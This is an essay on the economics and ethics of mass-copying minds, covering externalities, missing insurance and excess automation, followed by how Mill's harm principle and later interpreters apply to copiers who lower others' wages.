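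Bohn and Stuart (2015), in *Calculation of a Population Externality*, work out the general case for a government that limits greenhouse gas emissions. Firms buy permits to emit, and the government divides the revenue equally among the population. If e is emissions per worker and f(e) is output per worker, a permit costs f′(e), the value of what one more unit of emissions would add to output. Each person therefore receives f′(e) × e, and the cost that one more person imposes on everyone else is

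f′(e) × e.

Bohn and Stuart explain this amount in three ways: as the value of the emissions that others must give up under the limit to make room for the newcomer's, as the fall in output per person summed over the whole population, and as the part of the permit revenue that goes to the newcomer instead of everyone else. The fund works the same way. When the first copy joins, each incumbent's share falls from 10 to about 9.90, and the combined loss of the 100 incumbents equals the 9.90 that the copy receives.

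A tax on emissions therefore isn't enough, because it charges polluters for pollution but doesn't charge parents for reducing the shares that other people's children will get. Bohn and Stuart calculate that an efficient tax on a birth would equal the present value of the costs that the child and all its descendants impose in this way. They find that this tax is large under many assumptions. For a copy it could be larger still, since its descendants might arrive within days instead of decades, and discounting would reduce such early costs very little.

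This also complicates Hanson's claim that some redistribution would leave everyone better off. He gave no other answer when Finney asked what would happen if the political system counted uploads equally in redistributing wealth. In the lawyers' town, a redistribution that works pays 250 to the 100 incumbents and nothing to the copies. If the town instead taxed away the owners' entire gain of 500 and divided it among all 400 lawyers, each would get 1.25. Each incumbent would then have 3.75, less than the 5 they had before. Each copy would also receive 3.75 for work worth 2.50, so it would be profitable to make copies that cost more to run than they produce. A basic income for everyone would have the same effect unless something else limited copying.

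One solution is to give the incumbents permanent shares. Bohn and Stuart show that parents would take the full cost of a child into account if the government could create secure private rights to all future permit revenue, though they doubt that any government could bind its successors in this way. If each of the 100 original claimants permanently owned a hundredth of the fund, someone who made three copies would be back in the McCoys' position, with 10 to divide among four people, while every other claimant still received 10.

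The objection is that each of those copies would have a quarter of what other people have, because of a decision made before it existed. In *Each Child's Rights*, the economist Nic Tideman considers a similar case between countries. He argues that if everyone has an equal right to land and natural resources, nobody can tell the children of a fast-growing nation to make do with less because their parents had too many children. He would instead require the faster-growing nation to compensate the others. For copies, this would mean giving each one a full share and charging the copier for it. The charge would be hard to collect if the copier were as poor as the copies.

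### Who owns what a copy earns

The same literature also contains an argument that people may have too few children. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, imagine people who can work only when young and get no pleasure from having children. If children keep everything they earn, nobody will pay to raise one, so when the present generation grows old, there will be no workers and nothing to eat. If parents can claim part of a child's wage, they will have children, and at least the parents will be better off. In the full model, where parents also care about their children, the outcome is efficient only if no parent wants to take more from a child, or leave it less, than the law allows.

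An unborn child cannot sign a contract to repay its parents, and once it exists it has no reason to. Copying might solve this problem, because a mind can agree before duplication that whichever of the two wakes up as the copy will repay the cost, and the copy will remember agreeing. The hardware loan in Hanson's contract lawyer example relies on something like this. If the law instead let every copy start free of debt and keep its whole wage, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's reasoning suggests that copiers who had to pay the cost themselves would make too few copies.

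Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, objects to the standard behind this conclusion. Under the A-test, adding a person counts as an improvement whenever some existing people gain and none lose, however badly the new person lives. In the lawyers' town, suppose the owners added one more copy, who produced almost 2.50, paid them 0.10, and shared the rest among the existing residents. The change would pass the A-test. It would also pass the P-test if we assume that every life is better than none.

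Pérez-Nievas proposes that a new life should count as an improvement only if the new person is at least as well off as the people of the same generation who were already there. By that standard, he finds that many outcomes Schoonbroodt and Tertilt would correct are efficient, and he sees no need to reduce children's rights in those cases. For the lawyers, if the owners restored the incumbents to 5 and the copies earned 2.50, the copies' arrival might no longer count as an improvement. That depends on whether a person who runs on a computer can live as well on 2.50 as a human can on 5.

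Even without this change, an efficient outcome can include a great deal of poverty. In *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, Córdoba and Liu (2022) study economies with fixed resources in which people choose how many children to have. According to a summary from Wuhan University, where Liu works, more resources or better technology increase the population in the long run, but not consumption per person. The efficient outcome also has more poor people than rich ones, even when the planner in the model values everyone equally. The outcome Hanson forecasts, with many uploads on low wages, could therefore be efficient in the sense that population economists use, and the incumbents could be among the poor.

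## When falling wages also make an economy less efficient

The town's incumbent lawyers cannot insure their wages against the arrival of copies, and the case for efficiency assumes a market for such insurance. A client still gains every dollar a lawyer loses to lower fees. But if neither could insure beforehand, that dollar may be worth much more to the lawyer than to the client, in which case the client's gain does not offset the lawyer's loss.

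### A coin toss without insurance

Suppose two people each earn $36, and each one's utility is the square root of their income, so an extra dollar matters less the more they have. Both start with a utility of 6. Copying is about to raise one person's income to $81 and cut the other's to $4, and a coin toss will decide whose income rises.

| | Winner's income | Loser's income | Total income | Expected utility of each |
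|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 |
| Copying without insurance | 81 | 4 | 85 | 5.5 |
| Copying with full insurance | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 | about 6.5 |

Total income rises by 13. But each person now faces an even chance of a utility of 9 or 2, which averages 5.5, so before the toss both would vote against copying. If they could sign a contract under which the winner pays the loser 38.5, both would vote for it. Partial insurance would be enough, since a payment of 8 would bring the average just above the 6 they get without copying.

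Once the coin has landed, the winner has no reason to sign, because any payment to the loser would make the winner worse off. For the same reason, an economist who looked only at the result would not call it inefficient. The economist can see the inefficiency only by considering the situation before the toss.

This example illustrates the harm that missing insurance can cause, but it does not prove the general theorem about incomplete markets. It compares copying with no copying at all, and the remedy is to supply the insurance. The theorem is stronger because it applies even if nobody can ever supply the insurance. People who trade freely will then usually make choices that leave all of them worse off than some other set of choices would.

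### How prices can stand in for insurance

*Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives a small example of this. Two groups of equal size, A and B, each make a different good, and everyone wants some of both. The next year will be either wet or dry, with equal probability. Before they know which, people decide how to divide their effort between preparing for wet and dry conditions. Someone in group A can make 2 units if they prepare only for a wet year and it is wet, but only 1 unit if they prepare only for a dry year and it is dry. For group B, the numbers are reversed.

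Since nobody can insure against a bad year, people hedge. A member of group A makes about 1.12 units in a wet year and 0.44 in a dry one, and each person's expected utility is 1.2091. If everyone hedged a little less, by shifting effort toward their own good year, it would rise to 1.2106.

The improvement comes from prices. When group A produces more in a wet year, its good becomes cheaper, which helps the buyers in group B, who are having a bad year. In a dry year, group B's larger output helps group A in the same way. Each group therefore buys cheaper goods when it is poor and sells its own for less when it is rich, much like insurance. But no single producer can noticeably change a price, so nobody takes this effect into account.

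The gain is only about a tenth of one percent. In Lee and Zeckhauser's other example, where group B is eight times as productive in one kind of year as in the other, everyone would instead be better off if they all took fewer risks. So a government can't tell which activity to discourage just from the absence of insurance.

They also describe an exception, which they call being "all in the same boat". If everyone faces the same opportunities and risks, price changes don't help anyone at someone else's expense, and the problem disappears. The problem is likely to be worst when people's fortunes depend little on the state of the economy as a whole. Copying could be such a case, particularly if it reached lawyers years before accountants. If copies of every profession arrived together, workers would be in the same boat as one another, but not as the people who own the offices.

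### A test for when the losses cancel

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, worked out the general case. For a lawyer and her client, their result comes down to this formula:

ΔW = π × T × (m_client − m_lawyer)

Here π is the probability that copies arrive, and T is the amount the lower fee then transfers from the lawyer to the client. Each m is what a dollar received if copies arrive is worth to the lawyer or the client in today's dollars, leaving aside how likely that is. ΔW is the combined effect on the two of them, also in today's dollars.

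With full insurance, the lawyer would buy payouts for that event until a dollar in it was worth no more to her than to anyone else. The two m's would then be equal and ΔW would be zero, as in the usual argument that price effects cancel. Without insurance, a dollar in that event might be worth 1.50 to the lawyer and 0.80 to the client. If the event has a probability of one half and the fee falls by $100, ΔW is −$35.

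Each m compares a person's situation in one event with the same person's situation today, so this is different from the familiar point that money matters more to the poor. A rich lawyer who stands to lose half her income can have a higher m than a poor client whose income is secure.

Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that when markets are incomplete, small taxes and subsidies could almost always make everyone better off. The exceptions are special cases, such as an economy with only one good, which has no relative prices to change. But their result requires the government to compensate people who lose from the taxes, and they acknowledge that this takes a lot of information. They also leave out the political process, and note that critics may therefore deny that they have shown that improvement is possible in practice.

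The lawyers' town shows how such a tax could work. Suppose each copy costs 2 to run, and copiers keep making copies until the wage has fallen to 2. The town then has 625 lawyers, 525 of them copies. A tax of 0.01 per copy would raise the wage to 2.01, because copiers would have to cover the tax as well. The 100 incumbents would gain 1 in total. The office owners would lose about 6.22, or 1.03 if the government gave them the 5.19 in tax revenue.

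The tax thus moves 1 to the incumbents and wastes only 0.03. If money in that event is worth over 3% more to the incumbents than to the owners, the incumbents could have paid the owners in advance to accept the tax, and both would have been better off. But the waste grows quickly as the tax rises. A tax of 0.10 would give the incumbents 10 and cost the owners 12.83. Charging copiers for the entire fall in wages would still be a mistake.

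About six copies would never exist because of the smaller tax, which is a cost only if possible people count.

### Why nobody sells insurance against copies

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply this theory to machines that replace workers. They describe the fall in wages as a pecuniary externality, which is inefficient when people cannot insure against it. In an ideal market, people would buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. When an invention arrived, the winners would pay the losers under that contract, and everybody would welcome the invention. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that policies to compensate workers can make an economy more efficient. In their view, people who oppose such policies in the name of free markets have forgotten that a complete set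 of markets would include this insurance.

They give several reasons why this insurance does not exist. It is hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet. By the time people can describe the invention, it may already be so likely that insurance against it is expensive, so workers' ancestors would have needed to buy the insurance earlier. The natural sellers are the people who expect to gain from the invention, but they know more about it than the buyers do. They would also have less reason to invent if they had already promised the profits to others.

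Nobody can now buy insurance against displacement by a lineage, and all of these obstacles would apply to such insurance. Copying would add another, because policyholders could bring about their own displacement. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers can do little to speed up the progress of AI, but a lawyer insured against displacement by copies could sell the right to copy her and then make a claim.

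Hanson nevertheless thinks people should insure against an upload transition. In a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called Hanson's forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia", he said he disapproved of inequality among humans that resulted from some of them failing to insure. Without a policy to buy, they would have to rely on the diversified assets he had recommended in 2000. Hughes answered that he owned mutual funds but still felt that elites he could not hold to account were deciding his future. He wanted regulation to slow the transition and a basic income.

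People without savings would depend on redistribution. Hanson hesitated to support more redistribution because he could not tell who the deserving poor would be. Copies would be the poorest per head, but their lineages might be among the richest families. Humans would have much higher incomes, but would also need much more to live on. Treating the payments as insurance partly solves this problem, because they would go to people whose incomes had fallen, whether or not those people were now the poorest. Most copies would receive nothing, because they would have started life on the lower wage.

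Taxes also have costs. In the coin-toss example, the winner had to pay the loser only 8 to make copying worthwhile for both beforehand. If a third of the money were lost, through administration or because people worked less, the winner would have to pay about 22. If half were lost, no payment would be large enough, and both people would prefer no copying. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly conclude that people who stand to lose from technological progress will rationally oppose it if redistribution costs too much.

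*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds some practical difficulties. Firms may move their data centres or profits to countries with lower taxes, and well-funded companies may lobby for exemptions while the workers who would benefit from the tax are too scattered to resist. A tax meant to correct an externality also has to match the size of the damage, which is hard to measure. Copies could probably move abroad faster than almost any other business, but land cannot move. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that in the long run most of the gains from machine labour will go to whatever cannot be reproduced, which governments can tax without reducing the supply. If they are right, taxing those resources may be the cheapest way to fund compensation.

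### Do competing firms automate too much?

In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Beraja and Zorzi trace another inefficiency to a missing market for loans. Displaced workers take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms automate too quickly because they ignore that automation lowers these workers' incomes just when they most need money. In the 2022 version, Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation would raise welfare by 4%. The government in their model would want to slow automation even if it did not care about redistribution, and the gains would still be considerable if it already ran generous social insurance.

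Almost the same reasoning applies to copying. A copied mind can replace a human lawyer immediately, while she may need years to retrain. The speed of copying would matter less if she could borrow against her future wages in another profession, but a bank may doubt that that profession will stay free of copies.

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make a more dramatic claim, that competition can lead firms to automate until both their workers and their owners are worse off. Their model has N identical firms, which can replace workers on any share of their tasks. Each replacement saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but the displaced worker then spends less on the industry's products. If ℓ is the spending lost per automated task, a firm loses only ℓ/N of it in sales and its rivals lose the rest. Fitting AI into the business also becomes more expensive as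 a firm automates more, at a rate k. Firms then automate too much, compared with what would maximise their joint profits, by

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task and k is 1. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income in the industry, so ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. No firm will stop there alone, because it would give up the savings from further automation and still lose sales when its rivals laid off workers.

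In the model, a basic income or a tax on profits leaves this incentive unchanged. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the excess automation, and a tax of 0.30 per automated task removes it. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think past evidence points to lasting losses for displaced workers, but say displacement on the necessary scale has not yet happened.

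The main weakness of this result is that Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses by adding up wages and profits in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In their basic model, AI produces exactly as much per task as a worker does, so when spending falls, the same quantity of goods sells at a lower price. Pigou had insisted on counting the buyers' gain when he defended the railways against the canals. Falk and Tsoukalas concede a version of this point for more productive AI, where they say their measure understates the gains in consumption. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the excess shrinks when Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption. Money that owners spend elsewhere also becomes income for other sellers, whom a model of one industry leaves out.

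The result is weaker still if the copies are persons, because they would spend their wages, unlike ordinary software. If the 0.30 in the example were a copy's pay and the copy spent half of it in the industry, the excess would fall from 30% of tasks to about 17%. It would stay close to 30% if copies spent nearly all their pay on electricity and hardware.

Later papers have changed other assumptions. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds an erosion of human capability, and finds that Falk and Tsoukalas's tax stays the same if all firms automate equally, though the total loss is larger if they don't. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, let wages adjust and count what buyers gain. In their model of a local economy, a firm that keeps a human team must pay it in good times and bad, whereas a firm that rents AI pays only for what it uses. When most firms keep their teams, those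 workers' spending makes it worthwhile for the other firms to keep theirs. When most firms automate, there are too few customers to support a team. The same economy can therefore settle in either state, and when both are possible, the one with human teams is better for the area as a whole.

That result holds only if a firm earns more from each additional customer with human involvement than with automation, for example because people can tailor a service or take responsibility for it. A copied lawyer could do both as well as the original, so firms would not have this reason to prefer a human team, and the economy could not reach the better of the two states.

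Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, is more cautious about what such models can show. In this model, workers cannot insure against their skills losing value. Automation lowers total consumption under one set of assumptions and raises it under another, and rough data put the US near the boundary between the two. But Bayraktar does not call the fall in consumption inefficient. That would require showing that a better outcome was feasible given existing markets.

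### Inefficiency without a wrong

If copiers make too many copies, a government has a reason to tax copying or to supply the insurance that markets do not, but it does not follow that any copier has wronged an incumbent. Greenwald and Stiglitz say that markets are incomplete and information is imperfect in practically all economies. If adding to the resulting inefficiency were a wrong, a human lawyer who took on weekend work would wrong every colleague without insurance. The people in Lee and Zeckhauser's first example would also be wrongdoers, though all they do is take too much care.

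The efficiency argument can also point to the wrong victims. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the uncorrected part of the loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who sell less. The displaced workers lose more, but if a firm paid its own workers for part of their loss, this would reduce the excess without removing it. Someone who thinks copying wrongs displaced lawyers is presumably objecting to the lawyers' losses rather than to lower profits at competing law firms.

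Most of the arguments in this section are that the lawyer should have had insurance, and insurance does not depend on anyone being at fault. If lightning burns down a house, the homeowner can claim on her policy although nobody has done anything to her. A lawyer insured against copies could likewise claim when her wage fell, even if every copier had acted within their rights. A public fund that replaced the missing policy would owe her the same payment, but she would still need a separate argument to show that the copiers owed her anything.

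## What Mill said about competitors and about large families

A public fund could pay a displaced lawyer without blaming anyone, but a government that wanted to stop people from making copies would have to coerce them, and would need to justify doing so. The best-known test for such a justification is the harm principle, which the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It permits coercion only to prevent harm to others. Coercion is not justified merely because it would make the person better off, or because everyone else thinks the person's choice is unwise or even wrong. The principle also covers the pressure of public opinion, so a campaign to shame copiers into stopping would need the same justification as a fine.

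### Losing a contest and lowering wages

In chapter 5, Mill applies the principle to people who lose to a competitor. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of others. Mill accepts this because he thinks people in general do better if such consequences do not deter them from pursuing their aims. He holds that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of suffering, and that society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

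A human lawyer who loses her clients to honest copies seems to be in this position. But later in the same chapter, Mill turns to people with many children. He says that in a country that is overpopulated, or at risk of becoming so, having more than a very small number of children who will lower wages by competing for work is "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour".

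He then defends laws in many continental European countries that forbade couples to marry unless they could show that they had the means to support a family. He thinks such laws violate no one's liberty, though whether they are wise depends mainly on local conditions and feelings. Where legal punishment would be unwise, he thinks people should still condemn marrying without such means.

Mill's two views are hard to reconcile. In each case somebody does something normally lawful, without lying or using force, and others lose because they face more competition. Yet Mill holds that the successful candidate has done nothing that calls for interference, while the parents have committed an offence against every worker in the country. Someone who makes 300 copies of a contract lawyer resembles both the candidate and the parents, since the copier adds competitors to a profession and also brings people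 into existence.

Part of the explanation may be that Mill also worried about the children. He calls it a crime against a child to create it without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life, and he thinks parents owe their children an education as well as food. A copied lawyer would arrive fully trained, so her copier would already have met the duty to educate her. But concern for the children cannot explain why Mill separately treats the effect on wages as an offence against other workers.

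### Saunders: harm is necessary but not sufficient

Saunders (2023), in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, defends an interpretation on which the two passages are consistent. He was replying to Endörfer, who had suggested that Mill exempts competitive losses from the harm principle. Saunders points out that the principle forbids coercion for any purpose other than preventing harm, but does not require society to prevent every harm.

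Mill uses the disappointed competitors to show that damage to others, though necessary to justify interference, does not always justify it. As Saunders observes, the example would be useless if competitors had suffered no damage. On this view, the losing candidate and the underpaid worker have both suffered harms that society has the authority to prevent. Society should usually leave competition alone because interfering would do more harm than good, but Mill evidently thought this was less true of large families.

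Mill's discussion of trade supports this interpretation. He calls trade "a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests, and he concludes that it falls within society's jurisdiction. Governments used to fix prices and regulate manufacturing processes, and Mill thinks they were right to stop because free competition provides cheaper and better products. He states that this argument is separate from the principle of liberty, and that restrictions on producers are wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that people want from them.

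The harm principle therefore does not exempt a copier from regulation. If 300 copies halve the wage in contract law, a government may in principle consider limiting their number, much as Mill allows it to consider safety rules for dangerous jobs. It would still need a strong case, because in *The Principles of Political Economy* Mill places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a legal prohibition, even when the conduct affects others. He asks much less of a government that only gives advice, or that offers a service and leaves people free to use another. A retraining scheme for displaced lawyers would be easier to defend than a quota on copies, although Mill notes that taxpayers have no choice about funding such schemes.

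Clients might object to a quota too. Mill criticises bans on alcohol and opium because they infringe the liberty of buyers, and he says that a higher price amounts to a prohibition for anyone who cannot afford it. A quota on copies would have that effect on a client who could pay a copy $400 for a contract but could not pay a human lawyer $500. But Mill might have given this objection less weight, because those bans are meant to keep a product from buyers, while a quota would do so only as a side effect.

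Saunders admits that one passage fits his interpretation badly. In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill complains that bad workmen pressure skilled ones not to accept higher pay for better work, and employers not to offer it. Mill seems to regard this as meddling in private business, although the bad workmen could say they were protecting themselves from competition. Saunders thinks Mill's enthusiasm for piecework may have influenced the passage. He also cites an 1869 essay in which Mill allows trade unionists to express disapproval and withhold favours, as long as they make no physical threats. By that later standard, human lawyers could criticise clients who hired copies, or refuse to help the copies, but could not threaten to destroy the computers.

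### Brink: no harm without a right

In *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink attributes to Mill a narrower idea of harm, in which an action harms someone only if it damages an important interest to which that person has a right. Brink's example is a widget seller who is clearly worse off after going bankrupt because a newcomer sells widgets at a big discount. Brink thinks Mill's official position is that the harm principle does not apply to such losses, and he finds it hard to see why it shouldn't. He would prefer Mill to reply that the losses are not harms in the relevant sense, because someone who loses a fair competition for a job had a right to compete for it but no right to the job.

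If Brink's preferred reply is correct, someone who makes 300 honest copies does not harm the incumbents, who had a right to look for clients but not to keep them. The harm principle would then forbid a quota meant to protect their wages, even if the quota did more good than damage.

There may be an exception, because Brink suggests that Mill may have meant the principle to protect only basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, association, and choosing one's own plan of life. A mind that copied itself to pursue two careers could perhaps claim that this was part of its plan of life, but a firm that made 300 copies to hire out could hardly claim the same. The state might therefore restrict the firm without showing that it had harmed anyone.

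Brink also considers an argument from consent. A boxer whose opponent breaks his nose in a match cannot fairly complain, because he accepted the risk. People who do business in a fair market may similarly have accepted the risk of losing. This might explain why Mill treats candidates and wage earners differently, since a candidate chooses to sit an examination, but most wage earners have no other way to support themselves. The lawyer's case is less clear. She chose a competitive profession, but if she qualified before anyone could copy a mind, she accepted the risk of losing to other graduates, not to hundreds of duplicates of one of them.

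The narrow idea of harm fits what Mill said about large families less well. If workers have no right to any particular wage, parents who lower wages by having many children have not harmed them, and Mill should not have called this an offence against workers. If workers do have such a right, it is hard to explain why members of an overcrowded profession lack it.

In another paper, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders argues that violating a right is enough for harm but is not necessary. Mill writes in chapter 4 that a person may hurt others without violating their rights, and that public opinion, though not the law, may then punish the offender. Since the harm principle restricts punishment by opinion too, such hurts must count as harms. Saunders also finds that Mark Tunick, a defender of the narrow idea, omits the word "first" when he quotes Mill's rule against injuring interests that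 count as rights. That word marks the rule as only the first item in a list. The second is to bear one's share of the work of defending society and its members from injury.

This would allow Mill to say both that the lawyer has no right to her clients and that people may blame a copier for ruining her. But it does not explain the marriage laws. If lower wages violate nobody's rights, they should justify blame but not a law. Perhaps the law is for the children's sake, and lower wages justify only the blame. Mill does not separate the reasons this way, and Saunders concedes that it is hard to find an interpretation of *On Liberty* that fits everything in it.

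### Turner: the harm principle as a rule against paternalism

Turner (2020) argues in *The Arguments of On Liberty* that readers have expected too much of the harm principle. It could protect all the freedoms Mill cared about only if "harm to others" had some restricted meaning, and Mill never specified one. Turner thinks the principle has a more limited purpose: to stop society from coercing adults for their own good. Mill's reason is that adults nearly always know more about their own good than anyone else does. Mill defends other freedoms with other arguments. For example, he admits that free discussion can worsen hostility between sects, but thinks its benefits are greater. Turner compares this argument with Mill's defence of free trade.

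A mind deciding whether to copy itself may well be the best judge of whether copying would be good for it. But it has no special knowledge of what is good for the other lawyers, so Mill's reason for leaving people alone does not cover the effect on their wages. On Turner's interpretation, as on Saunders's, society may therefore consider restricting a prolific copier. The copier would have to defend itself by appealing to the general benefits of competition.

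The copier might reply that a copy is just another instance of the original, so making one is a purely personal matter. Mill ridiculed a similar attitude in parents, who resented interference so much that one might think their children were literally part of them. A copier has a better case than a parent for claiming this, but the claim would only affect what the copier may do to the copy, because the lawyers who lose their clients are other people either way.

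The benefits of competition would include benefits to the copies. Turner (2023), in *John Stuart Mill*, quotes Mill's statement that practical rules should promote the happiness of mankind, "or rather, of all sentient beings". If copies are sentient, a government that followed Mill would have to consider them as well as the incumbents. But when Mill condemns large families for lowering wages, he does not weigh the additional children's happiness against that harm. He therefore probably would not have accepted the copies' enjoyment of life as an excuse for making too many of them.

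A broad idea of harm might include the distress of people who simply dislike copying. C. L. Ten argues, in the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, that Mill clearly rejected this idea. If Mill had thought that conduct others merely dislike did a little harm, outweighed by the value of freedom, he would have had to treat it as society's business. Instead he held that it did no harm, so there was nothing to weigh against freedom. Ten's argument would rule out a complaint from a neighbour who merely finds copies disturbing, but it does not by itself rule out one from a lawyer who has lost half her income.

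Saunders and Turner explain more of what Mill wrote about trade and families than the rights-based interpretation does. But even if the incumbent's loss is a harm that society may prevent, Mill says plainly that losing competitors have no moral right to protection from it.

### Whom could society coerce?

Besides the copier, several people contribute to the lawyer's loss. The copy offers to work for less, the client accepts, and the owners of the offices collect higher profits. If the harm principle allowed interference only with whoever directly causes a harm, a government might have to choose among them.

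Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill did not limit interference in this way. Mill wanted the law to deal more firmly with people who receive stolen goods, because without them there could be no professional thieves. He also thought society could compel people to testify in court or perform easy rescues. A bystander who lets a child drown has arguably not caused the death, so some interpreters conclude that Mill permits coercing anyone if that would prevent harm. Saunders does not commit to this reading, because Mill may have meant only people who contribute to the harm in some way.

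The wider view would make it easier to justify a tax on the office owners. In the lawyers' town, the owners could use a small part of their gain to restore every incumbent to a living wage. A government could require this to prevent destitution even if the owners had done nothing to cause it. Mill had some sympathy with that aim. Saunders quotes him as writing that society can, and therefore should, insure everyone against "the extreme of want".

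### When copying would be like having a large family

Mill condemned large families only in countries that had too many people or were in danger of having too many. He objected to parents having more than a very small number of children when those children lowered wages by competing for work, and he described the victims as people who live by their labour. Whether copying minds meets these conditions depends on the circumstances.

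The comparison with a country matters because Mill's disappointed competitors belonged to a single profession. People who fail in an overcrowded profession can try another, but if the whole country has too many workers, wages will be low everywhere. Mill does not give this as his reason for treating the cases differently, but it would be a good one. On this reasoning, three hundred copies of a contract lawyer would be ordinary competitors as long as other professions still needed people. Copies of lawyers, accountants and engineers all arriving together would be more like the children in Mill's large families.

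A large population does not by itself make a country over-peopled. If the owners in the lawyers' town acquired enough equipment to restore the old wage, nobody would have grounds to call the town over-peopled. But Mill also included countries that were only threatened with becoming over-peopled, and if copying is quick and cheap, that threat might never go away.

The condition about numbers is harder to apply. The first copy to join the 100 lawyers lowers the wage from 5 to about 4.98, a loss of only half a percent of each lawyer's pay. Brink raises a similar problem about people who fail to contribute to a public good, such as defence. Each failure does so little damage, spread over so many people, that it hardly seems to qualify as harm in Mill's sense. Mill could excuse a couple with two children on this ground and still blame a couple with ten. But wages depend on the total number of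 copies, so if each of the 100 lawyers makes three, the wage drops to 2.50, the same as if one firm had made 300.

Each lawyer would have good reason to make those three copies. Suppose that running a copy costs 2 and that each lineage pools its income. The first lawyer to make three copies would have about 13.7 after costs, compared with 5 for working alone. Once all the lawyers had done it, each lineage would earn 10 and spend 6 on its copies, leaving 4, which is less than each lawyer had at the start. But a lawyer who refused to copy while the other 99 went ahead would have only 2.51. The lawyers might therefore vote for a limit that none of them would observe alone. Finney described a very similar trap in 2000.

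Mill's usual argument for not deterring competitors is also weak in this case, at least from the workers' point of view. The town's total income after running costs rises from 1,000 to 1,400, but the owners gain 500 and the lineages lose 100. Someone who looked only at total income would not want a limit, but Mill judged large families by how they affected people who lived by their labour.

Mill's last condition would not be met if workers owned more. If the 100 incumbents jointly owned the offices, the arrival of a firm's 300 copies would cost them 250 in wages and bring them 500 in profits. Mill says that conflicts of interest between competitors often come from bad social institutions, though some would exist under any institutions. Saunders notes that Mill hoped for a more cooperative economy in which nobody was poor or had to fear that other people's ambition would push them back. The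 condition would be met in an economy where most people own little besides their ability to work. Each new copy would lower the existing copies' wages too, so the copies would be among the victims.

Even if copying met all of these conditions, the laws that Mill defended would do little for the incumbents. They required a couple to show that they could support a family, a requirement similar to the bond for each child's needs that Shulman and Bostrom mention. This might have stopped some poor couples from adding to the supply of labour, but a copy can start earning immediately, so a copier could pass the test whenever the wage exceeded the cost of running a copy. In the lawyers' town, with a wage of 2.50 and a cost of 2, all 300 copies would pass. The test would not stop anyone until the wage fell to 2, when copying would no longer be profitable anyway. The law would prevent copies from being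 created without enough to live on, but protecting the incumbents' wages would require a direct limit or tax on the number of copies.

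## Whether harms that pass through prices fall under the harm principle

On Saunders's reading, Mill never exempted competitive losses from the harm principle. Many later liberals do exempt them. They would let the state stop a firm from poisoning a river but not from ruining a rival with lower prices, and for the same reason they presumably would not let it stop someone from outcompeting others by copying minds. Endörfer argues that this exemption has no good basis.

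Endörfer's harm principle is stronger than Mill's. Mill only ruled out coercing competent adults on grounds other than preventing harm to others. Endörfer holds that the state always has some reason to interfere with conduct that harms others or is likely to, although other considerations may outweigh it. Saunders objects to attributing this version to Mill, but still considers Endörfer's argument a powerful challenge to modern liberals. Endörfer counts only severe losses as market harms, so a shopper who pays slightly more for bread has not suffered one, and holds that the state has no reason to step in when only companies lose. If copies are persons, they could suffer market harms too, for instance when a newer lineage drives them out of work.

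### Ann's apples and the poisoned river

In Endörfer's main example, Ann sells apples at a weekly market and has no other income. A company called CheapPears opens a stand next to hers and sells good pears for much less. All her customers switch, and she has to close. Endörfer compares her with villagers who develop liver problems because a drug company dumps waste in their river. Both companies have badly hurt people, but most liberals would restrain only the drug company.

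Endörfer thinks their best explanation is efficiency. On this view, the state may not interfere with voluntary trades that lead to an efficient outcome if doing so would make the outcome inefficient. Taxing the drug company corrects a distortion, whereas taxing pears creates one. The rule still allows welfare programmes and subsidies, as long as they don't interfere with efficient trades.

Endörfer's objection uses Coase's idea that people can bargain over pollution if bargaining takes little time or money and the law is clear about who may do what. Suppose a biased judge, a cousin of the drug company's chief executive, gives the company the right to dump its waste. The right is worth $500 to the company, and a clean river is worth $600 to the villagers. They pay the company $501 to stop. Compared with continued pollution, the company is $1 better off and the villagers are $99 better off.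 The outcome is efficient, and the villagers' loss is now the money they paid. Endörfer concludes that a non-market harm has become a market harm.

The same reasoning applies to an uglier case. Alice enjoys breaking legs and would pay $50 to break Bob's, while Bob values his unbroken legs at $60. He meets her on a walk at night, pays her $51 to leave him alone and goes home unhurt. If an efficient bargain is reason enough for the state not to intervene, the state may not protect Bob.

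Endörfer thinks this leaves defenders of the exemption with two options. They can keep it and stop protecting people like Bob and the villagers whenever a bargain is possible, which amounts to replacing the harm principle with a principle of efficiency. Or they can give up the exemption, as Endörfer recommends, and accept that the state has a reason to interfere on Ann's behalf too.

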